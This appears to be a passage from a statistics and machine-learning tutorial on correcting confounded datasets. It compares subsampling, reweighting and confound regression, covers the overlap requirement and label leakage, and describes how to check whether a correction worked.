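The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *weightflow* (2026), which describes survey software, expresses the same loss as a design effect, here 200/72 or about 2.8. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) also uses the formula, but cautions that it is not a general estimate of variance in that setting. The formula works well for a simple comparison of class averages. With noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error is 0.24σ after reweighting and 0.32σ after subsampling. It would have been 0.14σ if the laboratory had balanced the days from the start.

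If p is the share of each class measured on its usual day, subsampling keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of the data and reweighting is worth 4p(1 − p). For 200 samples, this gives:

| Split between the days | Kept by subsampling | Effective size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 200 | 200 |
| 70/30 | 120 | 168 |
| 90/10 | 40 | 72 |
| 99/1 | 4 | 8 |
| 100/0 | 0 | none |

Subsampling does at least as well as reweighting in some tests with neural networks, although reweighting looks better in theory. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on three datasets, each combining two sources, such as clinical notes from different places. They made the label about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the relation at test time. They measured the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of source and label.

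Ordinary training averaged 0.57. Repeating the rare combinations, which is much like reweighting, raised this to 0.64, and subsampling raised it to 0.65. The difference between the two is too small to matter. Fifteen other, more complex methods scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Neither repeating nor subsampling fully solved the problem. In predicting from hospital notes whether a patient would die, both raised the worst accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, which is still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

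Both methods also depend on choosing the right condition. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed differently for men and women. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which the model used to predict disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

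Conditions with many values are harder to balance. With hundreds of operators, some will have handled only a few samples of one class, and Tan and colleagues warn that the rarest category then limits how much data remains after subsampling.

### The overlap condition

In the last row of the table, all the As come from Monday and all the Bs from Tuesday. Subsampling would leave no examples, and reweighting would have to give weight to groups with no members. Both methods need each class to occur under each condition, a requirement statisticians call overlap, or positivity.

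Some correction programs produce an answer even when the batches don't overlap. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, explain how this goes wrong when one batch contains mostly young people and another mostly old people. The program has to estimate how the young batch would have looked at older ages, usually by extending a straight line. In their simulations, this worked at any degree of overlap when the true relation to age was linear, but when it was curved and the ages barely overlapped, the batches could differ as much after correction as before.

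One remedy is to estimate the batch effect only from people who have counterparts in both batches. If one batch has adolescents and adults and the other has adults and old people, the estimate uses only the adults. When too few counterparts remain, the method cannot estimate the effect.

They applied this to 27 collections of brain scans, matching scans only on age, sex and continent. For 242 of the 351 possible pairs of collections, fewer than 30 scans remained after matching, so the method made no comparison. A standard test that also accounted for age and sex usually found no difference between the two collections in such a pair, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that they were compatible. The limit of 30 is a choice, but many of the pairs had no overlap at all and could not have been compared under any limit.

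Bridgeford and colleagues also describe crossover designs, in which researchers measure the same people in every batch. These designs protect against many unrecorded differences between people if the people do not change between measurements or the order is random. A laboratory that still has its samples can similarly remeasure some of them under the other condition.

### Regressing out the condition can add label information

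Another approach, confound regression, changes the measurements themselves. Researchers fit a straight line that predicts each feature from the condition, then keep only what the line does not explain. When the condition is one of two collection days, this means subtracting Monday's average from Monday's values and Tuesday's average from Tuesday's. Like an unprotected ComBat correction, it also removes part of any real difference between the classes.

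Subtracting each day's average can also make the day easier to identify, the opposite of what researchers intend. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and its average is 0.52 on Monday and 0.48 on Tuesday. Before the correction, the feature is almost useless for predicting the day. Afterwards, Monday's values are −0.52 and 0.48, and Tuesday's are −0.48 and 0.52. The two days now have no value in common, so a decision tree can identify the day of every sample. In the 90/10 example, the tree can then predict the label with 90% accuracy from a nearly useless feature.

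Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed this on real data. They first used an extreme case in which the "condition" was the label itself, so a successful correction should have left nothing to predict. On heart disease data, a decision tree with two coarse features had an AUC of 0.74 before the correction and 0.99 afterwards, and the tree shrank from 117 nodes to five.

Features that take many values can also leak if their distribution is skewed or has several peaks. Subtracting the averages can then shift one group's values into a gap between the other group's peaks, where a flexible model can pick them out. More features make the problem worse. The team found leakage with decision trees, random forests and neural networks, but not with linear models.

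Their most realistic example concerned attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The dataset had 6,016 speech features from 126 people, half of whom had the diagnosis. A random forest's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the team regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. It would be optimistic to conclude that the correction had uncovered a hidden signal.

The team shuffled each speech feature among the participants to destroy any relation with the diagnosis, then regressed out the depression score alone. The AUC was 0.84, so most of the apparent success came from the correction. Depression scores were strongly correlated with the diagnosis (0.61), and the regression had added information about those scores to the features.

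This shuffling test is easy to add to any analysis that uses confound regression. A score clearly above chance reveals leakage, but a score at chance does not rule it out, because shuffling can also destroy the pattern that causes the leak. Hamdan and colleagues built an artificial example in which this happened. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, a later study of speech and mental performance, also found better predictions after removing sex, age and education. It attributes the gain to leakage, although the gain was small.

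Linear models can still show the overconfidence seen in the genomics cases, where researchers preserved class differences during the correction. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* found that larger samples do not eliminate this overconfidence.

### Choosing between the options

Collecting new samples is best when they are inexpensive or the dataset will be widely used, and it may take fewer than people expect. Suppose the 90/10 split were between two machines instead of two days. Adding 20 Bs on the machine that measured mostly As, and 20 As on the other, would raise the effective sample size from 72 to 180. Adding 40 samples in the old proportions would raise it only to 86. The laboratory should measure the new As and Bs in mixed order, or their measurement dates will correlate with class. If the split is between days, the laboratory can't add measurements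 to the old days, so it needs new days with both classes on each.

Restricting the dataset makes sense when part of it is sound, like the three gases in the wind-tunnel data that the experimenters had measured close together. This supports only a narrower claim, because results for three gases are weak evidence about ten. The remaining part also needs its own audit. In the balanced half of the Chinese mammography collection, for example, serial numbers still predicted the diagnosis.

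Correction is reasonable when researchers know and have recorded the condition, and each class has a fair number of samples under each of its values. Subsampling and reweighting are usually safer than confound regression because they leave the measurements unchanged. If the rare groups have only a handful of samples, the corrected dataset may be balanced but too small to learn from.

If a class occurs under only one condition and nobody can collect examples under others, researchers should stop using the dataset for that label, though it may still serve other purposes. Its maintainers should put a warning where people download it, because a published critique is easy to miss, as the continued use of the wind-tunnel data suggests.

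### Checking the repair

After subsampling or reweighting by day, comparing the model's accuracy on common and rare combinations of day and class is a better check than rerunning the metadata-only baseline. The day can no longer predict the class, so the baseline will score at chance whether or not the model still uses some related condition. In the example, the common combinations are As from Monday and Bs from Tuesday, and the rare ones are As from Tuesday and Bs from Monday. A model that uses only the day gets all the common ones right and all the rare ones wrong. A model that ignores the day should be about equally accurate on both, unless one group is harder for some other reason.

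These two figures also give the model's accuracy under any other split between the days, since overall accuracy is their weighted average. Tan and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test before deployment. In their experiments, performance in the worst group fell almost linearly as the relation between source and label moved away from the one in training. Accuracy on data like the training set did not reliably predict the size of the fall.

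The check needs examples with rare combinations of metadata and label that the model has not trained on, and the dataset has few of these. With 20 such examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about nine percentage points. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to ±5 points would take about 250 examples. Even a laboratory that cannot afford a new training set may therefore need to collect a new test set.

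A rise in accuracy after a correction is suspicious if the test data still contain the old correlation, because removing a shortcut should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The correction may have removed noise that hid a real signal, but it may also have leaked the label, so researchers should run the shuffling test before they trust the improvement.
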